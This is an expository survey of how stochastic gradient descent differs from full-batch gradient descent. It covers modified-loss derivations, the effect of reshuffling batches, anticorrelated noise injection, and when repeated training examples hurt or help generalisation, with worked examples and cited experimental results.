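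The drift hypothesis also implies that large-batch training should generalise like small-batch training once the missing penalty is added back. Roberts suggested adding it, and Novack, Kaur and colleagues (2022) did so for ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, in *Disentangling the Mechanisms Behind Implicit Regularization in SGD*. They divided each batch of 5,120 images into micro-batches of 128 and penalised the average squared length of the micro-batch gradients, which equals the squared length of the large-batch gradient plus a variance term. They tuned the step size for each method, as well as the strength of the penalty.

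| Test accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = 128 | 92.33 | 71.01 | 39.64 | 93.69 |
| B = 5,120 | 90.00 | 66.45 | 27.71 | 90.37 |
| B = 5,120 with penalty | 91.98 | 70.22 | 37.78 | 92.77 |

The penalty recovered most of the lost accuracy on all four image sets. This is the strongest evidence for the drift, since the large batches supplied little noise. However, Novack and colleagues tuned the penalty's strength, so the experiment does not test the value given by the theory. The baseline also only approximates GD, since a batch of 5,120 is about a tenth of CIFAR-10.

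They also repeated the experiment with micro-batches of 2,560, which split each batch in half, as in Roberts's derivation. This makes the variance term 39 times weaker, relative to the squared large-batch gradient, than with micro-batches of 128. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 64.23%, below the result with no penalty, and accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet reached only 31.96%. A variant of the penalty that uses labels drawn from the network's own predictions did better on Tiny-ImageNet, at 37.71%, but also failed on CIFAR-100. The results suggest that most of the penalty's benefit comes from its variance part.

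Lan, Schäfer and Liu (2025), in *A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent*, compared SGD with GD and with GD plus constant random noise on loss surfaces with two weights. They built each training loss by averaging 30 functions drawn with replacement from a pool of 30. The draw sometimes created a spurious minimum that was absent from the average over the whole pool. In one case that minimum was deeper and broader than the true one, but SGD still settled in the true one, where tr Σ was smaller. SGD had the lowest average test loss of the three methods. Constant noise adds diffusion but no pull towards low variance, so its higher test loss favours Roberts's view, though loss surfaces with two weights are very different from those of neural networks.

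Their theory also indicates that SGD controls only part of what makes a solution sensitive to its training data. Adding explicit variance penalties to SGD lowered its test loss further, both in a small regression model with 40 training examples and in a convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. From one starting point on the two-weight surfaces, plain SGD generalised badly but a penalised version generalised well.

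## Sampling with and without replacement

Roberts compared GD with two steps on the two halves of the training set. Real training has hundreds of batches per epoch. Shuffling them produces the drift towards low gradient variance, but drawing them independently does not, on average and to the same order in the step size. To show this, theorists use a modified loss, which adds a correction to the training loss so that smooth descent on it stays close to the algorithm's discrete steps.

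### The modified loss of full-batch descent

Let C be the training loss, so that ∇C = ḡ, and let H be its Hessian. Gradient flow is the limit of GD as η shrinks to zero and the number of steps grows to compensate. In this limit, the weights move continuously with velocity −∇C. A GD step with finite η leaves this path because it uses the gradient from its starting point for the whole step, while the direction of the flow changes continuously with the gradient.

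Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, calculated the difference with backward error analysis, a method from numerical analysis for studying approximate solutions of differential equations.

1. Over a time η, the flow on C moves the weights by −ηḡ + (η²/2)Hḡ, plus smaller terms. The second term arises because the gradient changes along the way.
2. A GD step moves them by −ηḡ exactly, so it lacks the term (η²/2)Hḡ.
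3. Hḡ is half the gradient of |ḡ|². Adding (η/4)|∇C|² to the loss therefore changes the flow's movement by −(η²/2)Hḡ, which removes the unwanted term.

Up to an error of order η³ per step, GD follows the gradient flow on

C + (η/4)|∇C|².

Along a direction with curvature λ, a GD step with ηλ = 0.2 multiplies the distance to the minimum by 0.8, compared with 0.819 for the flow on C and 0.803 for the flow on the modified loss. Once ηλ exceeds 1, GD jumps to the other side of the minimum at every step, which no flow in one direction can do. Barrett and Dherin could not calculate the step size at which the modified-loss approximation fails in a real network, but their experiments suggest that it holds for much of the range in common use.

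The extra term penalises places where the loss is steep. It does not help GD out of a local minimum, because the gradient is zero there and every local minimum of C is also a local minimum of the modified loss. It can, however, change which of a set of connected minima GD reaches. Barrett and Dherin illustrate this with a model that predicts y as a·b·x, fitted to one data point. Its minima form a curve, and GD with a larger step size ended nearer the flattest part. They also trained five-layer networks on MNIST, with 50 to 1,600 units per layer and step sizes from 0.0005 to 0.5. Among the networks that fitted the training set, those trained with larger steps had smaller gradients and higher test accuracy, both measured when test accuracy peaked. Adding the squared gradient to the loss of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 raised test accuracy by more than 12%.

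This penalty alone cannot distinguish SGD from GD, since GD has it too. It also appears only when updates are compared with gradient flow. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that full-batch GD leaves no residual if the reference is instead the plain displacement −η∇C. Finite steps also do not always favour small gradients. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) finds that the corresponding term for Adam involves the sum of the absolute gradient entries and typically makes that sum harder to reduce.

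### The term that shuffling adds

Smith, Dherin and colleagues extended the method to an epoch of m disjoint batches. Let g₁, …, g_m be the batch gradients and H₁, …, H_m the batch Hessians. They prove that the weights after one epoch, averaged over all orders of the batches, lie close to the gradient flow on

C + (η/4m) · (|g₁|² + … + |g_m|²).

The batch gradients average to ḡ, so the penalty splits into two parts:

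(η/4)|ḡ|² + (η/4m) · (|g₁ − ḡ|² + … + |g_m − ḡ|²).

The first part is the penalty GD also has. The second distinguishes shuffled SGD from GD and measures how much the gradients differ between batches. Averaged over ways of splitting the data into batches, it equals η/(4B) · tr Σ · (N − B)/(N − 1), where the last factor is close to 1 for small batches.

The proof expands an epoch in powers of η. To first order, the batches move the weights by −η(g₁ + … + g_m) = −mηḡ, in whatever sequence they are used. To second order, each batch's gradient changes because earlier batches have moved the weights. This adds η²H_j g_k for every pair in which batch k comes before batch j.

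The order of the batches is random, but every order has a mirror image that runs backwards. If k precedes j in one, j precedes k in the other. Averaging the two gives half the sum over all pairs of different batches:

(η²/2) · (sum of H_j g_k over j ≠ k) = (η²/2) · (m²Hḡ − H₁g₁ − … − H_m g_m).

The gradient flow on C over a time mη already contains the term (η²/2)m²Hḡ. The remaining term is −(η²/2) times the sum of the H_k g_k. Since each H_k g_k is half the gradient of |g_k|², this term equals the penalty's contribution over a time mη.

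The minus sign appears because a batch never follows itself in a shuffled epoch, so those pairs are missing from the average of H_j g_k. With independent draws, a batch is as likely to follow itself as to follow any other, so the average is Hḡ, the same as for GD, and the disagreement term vanishes from the average path.

*Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) is consistent with this, although its result appears to contradict it. A mini-batch step is a GD step on the loss of that batch, k, so it follows the flow on the batch loss plus η/4 times the squared norm of the batch gradient g_k. This holds however the algorithm draws the batch, so independent batches seem to carry the penalty too. But the penalty is relative to the flow along the randomly chosen batch losses, which itself differs from a GD step by +(η²/2) times the average of H_k g_k, where H_k is the batch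 Hessian. The penalty contributes the same amount with a minus sign, so the two cancel and leave GD's step.

### A calculation with two examples

A model with one weight w and two training examples shows the effect. The examples have losses ½w² and (3/2)(w − 1)², with gradients w and 3(w − 1). The full-batch gradient is the mean of these, 2w − 1.5, so the training loss is lowest at w = 0.75. Training starts at w = 0 with learning rate η = 0.1.

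GD moves to 0.15 and then to 0.27. A step on the first example multiplies w by 0.9, and a step on the second replaces w by 0.7w + 0.3. Independent draws with B = 1 give four equally likely sequences:

| Examples, in order | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|
| first, first | 0 | 0 |
| first, second | 0 | 0.30 |
| second, first | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| second, second | 0.30 | 0.51 |

The four results average 0.27, the same as GD. Shuffling can produce only the two middle rows, which average 0.285. The excluded rows average 0.255, so leaving them out raises the mean by 0.015.

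The modified loss predicts this shift. The two gradients differ from their mean by 1.5 − w and w − 1.5, so the disagreement penalty is (η/4)(w − 1.5)². Its minimum is at w = 1.5, where both examples have the same gradient. At w = 0 the penalty's slope is −0.075, which moves the weight by 0.2 × 0.075 = 0.015 over an epoch of duration mη = 0.2.

If training continues, the average weight under independent draws approaches 0.75, the minimum of the training loss. Under shuffling, the average at the end of each epoch approaches 0.770, close to the modified loss's minimum at 0.767. Shuffling also reduces the weight's long-run standard deviation, from about 0.13 with independent draws to about 0.02 at the end of an epoch. Although the shuffled weight's average is further from the training loss's minimum, its training loss exceeds the minimum by only 0.0008 on average, compared with 0.016 for independent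 draws.

The calculation is an instance of least-squares regression. For this problem, *Error dynamics of mini-batch gradient descent with random reshuffling* (Lok, Sonthalia and Rebrova, 2024) derives the average path exactly for any number of weights and batches, without assuming a small step. It shows that drawing independently from a fixed set of batches gives the same average path as GD. With shuffling, the limit depends on the step size when there are fewer weights than examples and the labels contain noise. When there are at least as many weights as examples, shuffling and GD typically reach the same limit by different paths. This agrees with the modified loss, whose disagreement term vanishes when a model fits every example.

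At large step sizes, shuffled SGD can converge when SGD with independent draws diverges. With η = 1.1 in the two-example problem, GD multiplies the distance to its minimum by −1.2 at every step and diverges, and so does the average iterate under independent draws. A shuffled epoch multiplies the distance to its own limit by 0.23, so shuffled SGD converges, but its limit is about 1.93, far from the minimum of the training loss. Lok and colleagues show numerically that shuffled SGD can converge at step sizes where GD diverges.

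Lok and colleagues also calculate test error, but for the averaged weights. The expected test error of an actual run is higher by an amount that depends on how much runs vary between shuffles.

Theorists who study convergence usually care about that variation. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026), the error in minimising the training objective after T single-example steps falls like 1/T with replacement and like N/T² with reshuffling, which is faster when T is large. The drift complicates this kind of analysis. *Shuffling the Data, Stretching the Step-size* (2026) lists the bias of a reshuffled epoch as a key difficulty, and adds calibrated Gaussian noise to make it tractable.

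### Adding the penalty to the loss

Smith, Dherin and colleagues tested whether the penalty can account for the benefit of large steps. They trained a small Wide-ResNet, a convolutional image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for 6,400 epochs at B = 32, without momentum, batch normalisation or step-size decay. They varied the step size η in one set of runs. In another, they fixed η at 2⁻⁹, about 0.002, and added the average squared mini-batch gradient to the loss with a coefficient λ/4. According to the theory, λ should then have the same regularising effect as the step size.

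Without the penalty, test accuracy was highest at a step size of 2⁻⁶ (about 0.016), 16 times the step size that gave the highest training accuracy (2⁻¹⁰). The best penalty coefficient was also λ = 2⁻⁶, and with it a step size of 2⁻⁸ gave both the highest test accuracy and the highest training accuracy. Large steps had thus lost most of their special advantage for test accuracy.

The match was less exact for a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, where the best λ was eight times the best η. Accuracy was already very similar at twice the best η, so the curves are flat near the top and the factor of eight overstates the disagreement. In both sets of experiments, the reported accuracy is each run's highest test accuracy, averaged over the best five of seven runs, which favours settings whose results fluctuate.

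Their second experiment tested whether SGD's benefit comes from the noise itself, whose effect in the limit of small steps depends only on η/B. They replaced each step of size η with n steps of size η/n on the same batch. To first order in η, this leaves the update and the strength of the noise unchanged, but it makes the penalty n times weaker. For a larger Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10, trained for 400 epochs at B = 32 with the step size tuned for each n, test accuracy fell from 93.5% at n = 1 to 88.8% at n = 16. A shortage of updates cannot explain the drop, because the runs with n = 16 made 16 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy depended on η/n and hardly varied with n when η/n was fixed.

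Both experiments suggest that the benefit comes from finite step size, but they do not isolate the effect of disagreement between batches. The explicit penalty includes |ḡ|² as well as the disagreement term, and splitting a step into n parts weakens both equally.

The proof also needs mη to be small, because it discards terms of order m³η³, but mη was not small in the experiments. At B = 32 an epoch of CIFAR-10 has about 1,560 steps, so mη is about 3 at η = 2⁻⁹ and about 24 at η = 2⁻⁶, the best step size on the original loss. Smith, Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that higher-order terms may matter at practical step sizes, and that the series does not converge near the point of instability. The agreement at η = 2⁻⁶ is therefore good evidence that the penalty acts as a regulariser, but weaker evidence for the derivation.

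### Flat and steep directions

Beneventano's *On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement* addresses this gap by allowing large curvature and large values of c = mη, while still assuming that the weights move little in an epoch. For published training recipes, the paper lists values of c between 0.8 and 78 for a DenseNet on CIFAR, and between 4.7 and 470 for a ResNet-152 on ImageNet. Momentum of 0.9 makes the effective value ten times larger.

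The main theorem says that, on average, a shuffled epoch differs from the same number of steps of GD, or of SGD with replacement, by one extra step on a weighted version of the gradient variance. Near a stationary point, the weight depends on the curvature λ of the direction in which the weights move:

- where cλ is small, the weight is about c/4, as in the result of Smith, Dherin and colleagues;
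- where cλ is large, but λ is below 1/η, it falls to about 1/(2λ), or lower still if the noise also lies in a steep direction.

For c = 39 and λ = 1, the weight is 0.5 instead of 9.75. Most of the drift disappears in a steep direction because the loss pulls the weights back within about 1/(ηλ) steps, much less than an epoch, so the effect of early batches fades before the late batches arrive. Kühn and Rosenow's formula for the correlation between successive noise terms gives a similar boundary, at cλ of about 3 without momentum.

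So shuffled SGD behaves like SGD with replacement in steep directions, and in flat directions it also drifts towards lower gradient variance. This matters for networks with many more weights than examples, because their minima tend to form connected regions with many flat directions. GD stops when it reaches such a region, but shuffled SGD can keep moving through it as long as some gradient variance remains. Each epoch moves it by about η²m/(4B) times the slope of tr Σ.

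The same drift affects saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss falls away in some direction. GD that starts exactly at a saddle stays there, but the disagreement penalty generally has a non-zero slope at a saddle, which pushes shuffled SGD away. Any component of this push along the escape direction grows by a factor of 1 + η|λ| per step, where λ is now the negative curvature. Beneventano estimates that escape takes a number of steps proportional to 1/(η|λ|), up to logarithms. Published guarantees scale as |λ|^−3.5 steps for SGD with replacement and |λ|^−2 steps for GD with added Gaussian noise.

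This comparison exaggerates the advantage. The published figures are proven upper bounds on escape time, while Beneventano's is an estimate for the average path and assumes that the drift points in a direction that leads away from the saddle. Independent noise also displaces the weights from a saddle, and the loss amplifies that displacement as fast as it amplifies one caused by drift. The drift can also create new points where the weights get stuck, because the penalty's push exactly cancels the gradient there.

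Smith, Dherin and colleagues conclude that SGD approximately minimises a specific function. Beneventano's theorem is more general, but the push it describes depends on the path SGD takes, and in general there may be no single function that SGD minimises. The theorem therefore predicts which way SGD moves in flat regions, but not which minimum it finally reaches.

### What independent batches can do through their variance

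SGD with independent batches gives the same weights as GD, averaged over the random draws, when the per-example losses are quadratic, as in the two-example problem. For other losses, the average weights differ from GD's starting at order η³, because the average gradient over the possible weights differs from the gradient at the average weights. The variance of the weights therefore affects their average.

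The loss ½u²v² on two weights, u and v, has a minimum at every point with v = 0. These minima form a valley whose walls have curvature u². GD stops when v reaches zero, whatever the value of u. If sampling noise adds independent errors with variance 1 to the gradient in v, then v keeps fluctuating with variance about η/(2u²). The gradient in u is uv², which averages about η/(2u), so u shrinks and the valley becomes flatter. With η = 0.01, u falls from 2 to 1 in about 30,000 steps.

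Here variance across the valley causes a drift along it, moving u by about η²/(2u) per step, the same order in η as the drift from shuffling. This drift needs noise that persists at the bottom of the valley, so it stops in a network that fits every example exactly. It also occurs with shuffled SGD in directions that are steep enough, because there the effect of each batch's noise on the weights decays long before the rest of the epoch can compensate for it.

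An experiment in Beneventano's paper shows both mechanisms. A small network with one hidden layer was trained to fit a W-shaped set of points, and GD settled in a poor local minimum in fewer than 400 steps. Starting from that minimum with the same settings, SGD with and without replacement both escaped and reached a global minimum, but the version without replacement escaped sooner and oscillated less. Beneventano concludes that the two can reach equally good minima by different routes and at different speeds. The difference may be too small to see in a practical network, since both sampling schemes gave 95.70% accuracy in a CIFAR-10 test.

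### Anticorrelated noise in full-batch descent

Shuffling makes the noises within an epoch cancel. Orvieto, Kersting and colleagues (2022), in *Anticorrelated Noise Injection for Improved Generalization*, studied cancellation separately from sampling, by adding artificial noise to GD. The usual method, perturbed gradient descent (PGD), adds an independent random vector ξ to the weights at every step. Their variant, Anti-PGD, adds the difference between the new vector and the previous one:

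θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇C(θₜ) + (ξₜ₊₁ − ξₜ).

Consecutive perturbations have a correlation of −½, and each vector cancels itself one step later. Subtracting the current noise from the weights, zₜ = θₜ − ξₜ, turns the rule into

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − η∇C(zₜ + ξₜ).

In these coordinates, Anti-PGD is GD with the gradient evaluated at a randomly shifted point. If each entry of ξ has variance σ², averaging over the shifts gives, to leading order, GD on the modified loss C + (σ²/2) tr H, where H is the Hessian of C. This biases Anti-PGD towards minima where tr H, the sum of the curvatures, is small.

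Independent noise is much less effective at this, because it accumulates in flat directions. For example, if a GD step multiplies the distance to a minimum by 0.99 in some direction, then by the paper's formulas the variance of the weight settles at about 50σ² under PGD and about σ² under Anti-PGD.

In the valley above, accumulated noise can push the model towards sharper minima. Let u now be a list of d weights, so that the loss is ½v²|u|² and a small |u| means a flat minimum. Under independent noise, the fluctuations in v reduce |u|² by about σ² per step, but the random walk in u increases it by dσ², so the model moves towards sharper minima when d > 1. Under Anti-PGD the random walk cancels, and only the reduction in |u|² remains. Orvieto and colleagues prove a version of this. In sufficiently many dimensions and for suitable noise levels, PGD drifts to the sharp side of a region around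 its starting point, while Anti-PGD moves to the flat side.

They compared the methods on two small regression-type problems and on a ResNet-18-like network trained on CIFAR-10. For the network, they approximated GD with batches of 7,500 images, the most that five graphics processors could hold, and used B = 128 for SGD. All methods had step size 0.05 and momentum 0.9, and they turned off the artificial noise after 250 epochs so that the weights could settle. The paper plots the accuracies but does not list the values. In all three problems, Anti-PGD found flatter minima and generalised better than GD or PGD. It eventually overtook SGD too, although SGD was sometimes ahead early on. On CIFAR-10, PGD did not match Anti-PGD at any noise level.

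In another test, noise began at epoch 75, after large-batch training had converged without it. Anti-PGD recovered from the poor minimum much better than PGD and came close to SGD's accuracy. Combining anticorrelated noise with mini-batch noise improved the results further.

These results show that the correlation of noise over time can affect generalisation even when each perturbation is random and contains no information about the data. But they are only indirect evidence about shuffling. Anti-PGD cancels each perturbation at the next step, whereas shuffling cancels noise gradually over an epoch. Anti-PGD's noise also has the same size in every direction and does not shrink as the network fits its data. Finally, Anti-PGD penalises the curvature of the loss directly, while shuffled SGD penalises disagreement between gradients. Orvieto and colleagues suggest choosing batches so that successive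 gradient noises are more strongly anticorrelated, which would test the idea on sampling noise itself.

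## Fresh examples and repeated examples

Shuffled SGD starts to repeat examples in its second epoch, and GD at its second step. Theorists have proved that repeating examples can ruin the result on some problems and improve it on others. Experiments with neural networks also give different results for one pass over the data and for many.

### Why the first use of an example is special

An unused example gives an unbiased estimate of G, the gradient of the loss on the whole population, which no algorithm can compute from a finite training set. The current weights depend only on the examples already used, so a new example is independent of them and its gradient at those weights averages to G. If SGD uses each example only once, it therefore descends the population loss, with noise but without systematic error. *Lectures on optimization* (2026) notes that this method, which theorists call one-pass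 SGD, can take no more steps than there are examples.

Suppose the loss on an example z is ½(w − z)², where z is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The population gradient at w is w, and the best weight is 0. With a learning rate of η = 0.5, a step from w = 0 on an example with z = 1 moves the weight to 0.5. A new example has a gradient of −0.5 or 1.5 there, which average to the population gradient of 0.5. The first example has a gradient of −0.5, so a second step on it moves the weight further from 0. If the first example had z = −1, the signs would flip, but the second step would still move the weight away from 0.

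Only GD's first step has an unbiased gradient, while shuffled SGD's gradients stay unbiased for a full epoch, as in Roberts's two-step comparison. If SGD instead draws single examples independently from a training set of 50,000, it first repeats an example after about 280 steps on average.

For convex losses, unbiased gradients lead to a guarantee. Suppose the loss on every example has a slope of at most 1 and the best weights θ* lie within distance 1 of the start. A step with gradient g changes the squared distance to θ* as follows:

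|θₜ₊₁ − θ*|² = |θₜ − θ*|² − 2η g·(θₜ − θ*) + η²|g|².

Because g is unbiased, g·(θₜ − θ*) has mean G·(θₜ − θ*), which by convexity is at least the excess population loss, the amount by which the population loss at θₜ exceeds the minimum. The squared distance from θₜ to θ* starts at 1 or less and cannot fall below zero, so summing over T steps bounds the excess loss, averaged over the run, by 1/(2ηT) + η/2. With η = 1/√T the bound is 1/√T, so reaching an error of ε takes about 1/ε² steps and as many examples, or 10,000 of each for ε = 0.01, however many weights the model has.

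The same calculation works for GD with the training loss in place of the population loss, because ḡ is the exact gradient of the training loss at every step. This version of the calculation does not bound the loss on new data.

### Convex problems on which repetition is costly

Amir, Koren and Livni (2021), in *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)*, proved that GD has no guarantee as good as SGD's. Their setting, stochastic convex optimisation, is the one above: convex losses with bounded slopes, weights confined to a ball, and no limit on the number of weights. For any η and T, they construct a problem on which the excess population loss of GD is at least a constant times

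η√T + 1/(ηT),

until it reaches a fixed size. The term 1/(ηT) is large when GD has not moved far enough, and η√T comes from overfitting. An error of ε requires ηT to be at least about 1/ε and η√T to be at most about ε. Dividing one by the other gives √T ≥ 1/ε², so GD needs about 1/ε⁴ steps. For ε = 0.01 that is 100 million steps instead of 10,000, ignoring constants. At η = 1/√T, the step size from the SGD guarantee, η√T equals 1 however long GD runs. An earlier upper bound by Bassily and colleagues shows that 1/ε⁴ steps are also enough, if η is only about ε³.

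The construction hides a trap in weights that the training set happens not to test:

1. Each example switches on a random half of the weights. Moving a weight below zero adds to the loss on examples that switch it on and costs nothing on the others.
2. With N training examples, a given weight is off in all of them with probability 2⁻ᴺ, which is about one in a million for N = 20. If the model has enough weights, at least T of them are off throughout the training set. The training loss cannot detect movement in these "bad" weights.
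3. Each example also adds a very slight tilt to the loss. The tilts combine so that the first GD step raises a weight above zero only if it is off in every training example.
4. The last part of the loss is the value of the largest weight, if that is positive. Its gradient involves only the largest weight, so GD pushes that one down by η, then the next largest at the following step, and so on.

After T steps, T bad weights sit at about −η each, so together they form a vector of length η√T. This vector adds no loss on the training examples, but about half of these weights are on for a new example, which adds a loss of order η√T. GD moves these weights because its first gradient already contains information about which weights are off in all N examples. One-pass SGD cannot have this information, since its weights never depend on examples it has not yet used.

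Adding an L2 penalty of strength λ does not help GD much. Amir, Koren and Livni show that the excess loss is then at least of order λ + 1/(λ√T), so GD again needs about 1/ε⁴ steps to reach excess loss ε.

In *Never Go Full Batch (in Stochastic Convex Optimization)*, Amir, Carmon and colleagues (2021) extended the lower bound to every method that uses the training set only through its exact average loss and gradient. This covers momentum, adaptive step sizes, any penalty chosen without looking at the data, and GD with added random noise. With N examples, SGD reaches an error of about 1/√N after N gradient computations. A full-batch method needs about N² steps to reach the same error, and each step takes N gradient computations, for a total of about N³. For 1,000 examples, that is a billion computations instead of a thousand. Since the bound still holds when noise is added to GD, SGD's advantage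 on these problems comes from its access to individual, unused examples rather than from randomness as such.

The advantage can disappear by the end of SGD's second epoch. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved that from the end of the second pass onwards, the worst-case excess loss of SGD is also of order η√T + 1/(ηT). With η = 1/√N, the best choice for one pass, the excess loss is about 1/√N after the first pass and can be a constant after the second. This holds whether SGD reshuffles between epochs or repeats the same order, and for independent draws after about N log N steps. By the end of the first pass the weights can encode the whole training set, and later gradients can steer them towards a solution that fits only that set. How fast the excess loss grows during the second pass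 is still unknown.

They also show that, even after one pass at this step size, the training loss and the population loss can differ by a constant amount, although the population loss is close to its minimum. A small generalisation gap therefore does not explain why one-pass SGD works in this setting.

All of these results are worst cases for losses with kinks. In the construction above, the gradient of the largest-weight term jumps from one weight to another, so a tiny tilt can redirect a full-sized step. For smooth convex losses, known upper bounds have a term ηT/N in place of η√T. At η = 1/√N, training for K epochs then adds about K/√N to the bound, which is 0.1 for ten epochs on 10,000 examples. Vansover-Hager and colleagues leave the exact behaviour in the smooth case open. The 2021 constructions also need more than 2ᴺ weights, but later constructions, including the one for the two-pass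 result, need only a number proportional to N.

Repeating data seems to do much less harm to language models in practice. Lin, Wu and Bartlett (2025), in *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse*, cite a 2023 experiment by Muennighoff and colleagues in which up to four passes over the same text worked approximately as well as new text. Other researchers have found that repeating even a small fraction of the data harms language models, but no one has reported a collapse after one extra pass.

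### Smooth problems on which noise only adds error

For linear regression with a squared loss, theory favours GD. In *Implicit Regularization or Implicit Conditioning?*, Paquette, Paquette and colleagues (2022) studied SGD that draws single examples independently from a fixed training set. They proved that, in the limit of many weights and many examples, its training and test losses match those of a diffusion, a gradient flow with random noise whose strength depends on the current training loss.

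The average position of this diffusion is the position of gradient flow. Because the test loss is convex, SGD's average test loss is at least as high as gradient flow's. For example, if the test loss is ½w² and gradient flow has reached w = 0.1, its loss is 0.005. If SGD is equally likely to be at −0.1 or 0.3, its average loss is 0.025. So if gradient flow overfits, SGD does too. The argument also holds when the test data come from a different distribution.

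The damage is often small. With a constant step size η and no L2 penalty, the excess test loss settles at a level proportional to η, the remaining training loss and the total curvature of the test loss. It vanishes if the model fits its training set exactly or if η shrinks to zero at a suitable rate. Paquette and colleagues find that SGD's real benefit is speed. On several standard image datasets, SGD would converge faster than full-batch descent with momentum for the same amount of computation.

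This rules out any benefit from the noise of independent draws on quadratic losses. Shuffling could still help, because it changes the average path, and Paquette and colleagues say that noise may still help on non-convex problems.

Paquette and colleagues let both methods reuse their examples. Lin and colleagues ask what happens if SGD stops after one pass. They assume that the inputs vary by i⁻ᵃ along the i-th direction and that this direction accounts for i⁻ᵇ of the target, with a larger than b and b larger than 1. Their error rates follow from a short calculation, for a large model and η near 1:

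- SGD takes about iᵃ steps to learn direction i, so L steps learn the first L^(1/a) directions.
- The directions not yet learned leave an error of about L^((1−b)/a).
- Label noise adds an error of about 1/N for each learned direction, or L^(1/a)/N in total.

One-pass SGD must stop at L = N, while the error from label noise is still small. The two errors balance at L = N^(a/b), which takes N^(a/b − 1) passes. For a = 2, b = 1.5 and a million examples, SGD learns about 1,000 directions in one pass, with an error of about 0.03. In a hundred passes it learns about 10,000, and the error falls to about 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms. GD does better than multi-pass SGD with the same number of steps, for the reason Paquette and colleagues give, but each GD step takes N times as much computation.

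One-pass SGD sometimes beats GD in linear regression, even when GD is stopped at the best time. In *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) found that the error of GD falls faster by a power of N on some problems, and that of SGD does on others. If the variances of the inputs decay fast and smoothly, as in the power law above, GD is never worse by more than a constant factor. The problems on which SGD wins have less regular variances. Wu and colleagues built them from the theory of benign overfitting, which describes models that fit noisy data exactly and still predict well.

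### Functions that are easier to learn from repeated examples

Repeating examples can also help a network find which input features matter. Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, trained small networks on random inputs with d = 5,000 entries. The label depended on the input only through its component z along one hidden direction. One algorithm used the same 15,000 examples at every step, and the other drew 15,000 new ones for each step.

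For the label z³ − 3z, the algorithm that reused its batch found part of the hidden direction in two steps, while the algorithm with new examples learned nothing. This label is uncorrelated with z, because the average of (z³ − 3z)·z is zero, so the average gradient on new examples gives no information about the direction. But the first step adds a multiple of each example's input to the weights, so when an example is reused, the network's response to it depends on its label. The second gradient therefore contains nonlinear functions of the label, such as its cube, and the average of (z³ − 3z)³·z is 324. According to earlier theory, ordinary one-pass SGD with single examples needs on the order of d² steps for such a target, or 25 million here.

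Both algorithms learned the direction when the label was tanh(z), which is correlated with z, but neither learned it within a few steps when the label was an even function of z. An even function takes the same value at z and −z, so no function of the label is correlated with z, and repeating examples cannot create that correlation.

Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD*, point out that one-pass SGD could match the gain of Dandi and colleagues' algorithm by using a modified loss. To find an advantage that no such change can reproduce, they studied the even label z². One-pass SGD needs about d log d examples to find the direction, although about d examples contain enough information. Full-batch descent on a loss that rewards correlation between the prediction and the label also needs about d log d, because a few examples with very large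 labels dominate its gradient. Capping the square removes these outliers, and full-batch descent then succeeds with about d examples, while one-pass SGD with the same capped function still needs d log d. For d = 5,000, the logarithm is about 8.5, so the advantage is modest. The lower bound for SGD covers only step sizes up to about 1/d, the largest that the analysis treats as stable.

They also prove that GD on the squared loss, from a small starting point, recovers the direction exactly with about d examples and log d steps.

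### One pass and many passes with neural networks

Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, tested whether small batches help neural networks that see each example only once. They trained three models, each on a large dataset in a single pass and on a small subset over many epochs:

| Model | Single-pass data | Subset for many epochs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-5m, 5 million synthetic images similar to CIFAR-10 | 50,000 images |
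| ConvNeXt-T, a larger image classifier | ImageNet, ten epochs with random crops and flips | 128,000 images |
| GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million weights | C4, a collection of web text | about 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) |

One study compared batch sizes at equal numbers of steps. In multi-epoch training, large batches were ahead at first but levelled off at a worse test loss than small ones. In single-pass training, large batches stayed ahead throughout. The result was the same on all three datasets, although the ImageNet run only approximates a single pass.

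Two explanations fit the single-pass result. Noise might send SGD to a different and worse kind of solution. Vyas and colleagues call this a fork in the road. Or small batches might follow the same path as noiseless descent on the population loss, but with more error around it, which is their "golden path" hypothesis. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) restates this hypothesis as an inequality in which the population loss of GD is never above that of SGD, given a new batch at every step and the same starting weights.

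To separate the two explanations, Vyas and colleagues changed the batch size during training. They trained GPT-2-small with a batch size of 64 for 2,880 steps, 60% of the run, and then switched to 512 without changing the step size. The loss fell sharply, and its curve then nearly matched that of a run that had used 512 from the start, shifted in time. Switching from 512 to 64 after 960 steps raised the loss at once, and the curve then followed that of the small-batch run. If the small batch had led the model to a different region, we would not expect a larger batch to bring it back so quickly.

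Two models with similar losses can make different predictions, so Vyas and colleagues also measured the distance between the models' predicted probabilities. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, so predictions of 70% and 30% are 0.2 away from predictions of 50% and 50%. On CIFAR-5m, they switched a run from B = 32 to B = 512 after 1,500 of its 12,000 steps. At equal loss, the switched model was about as far from a model trained at 512 throughout as two models trained at 512 from different random starting weights were from each other. A model that stayed at 32 was further from the model trained at 512. The result was similar on C4.

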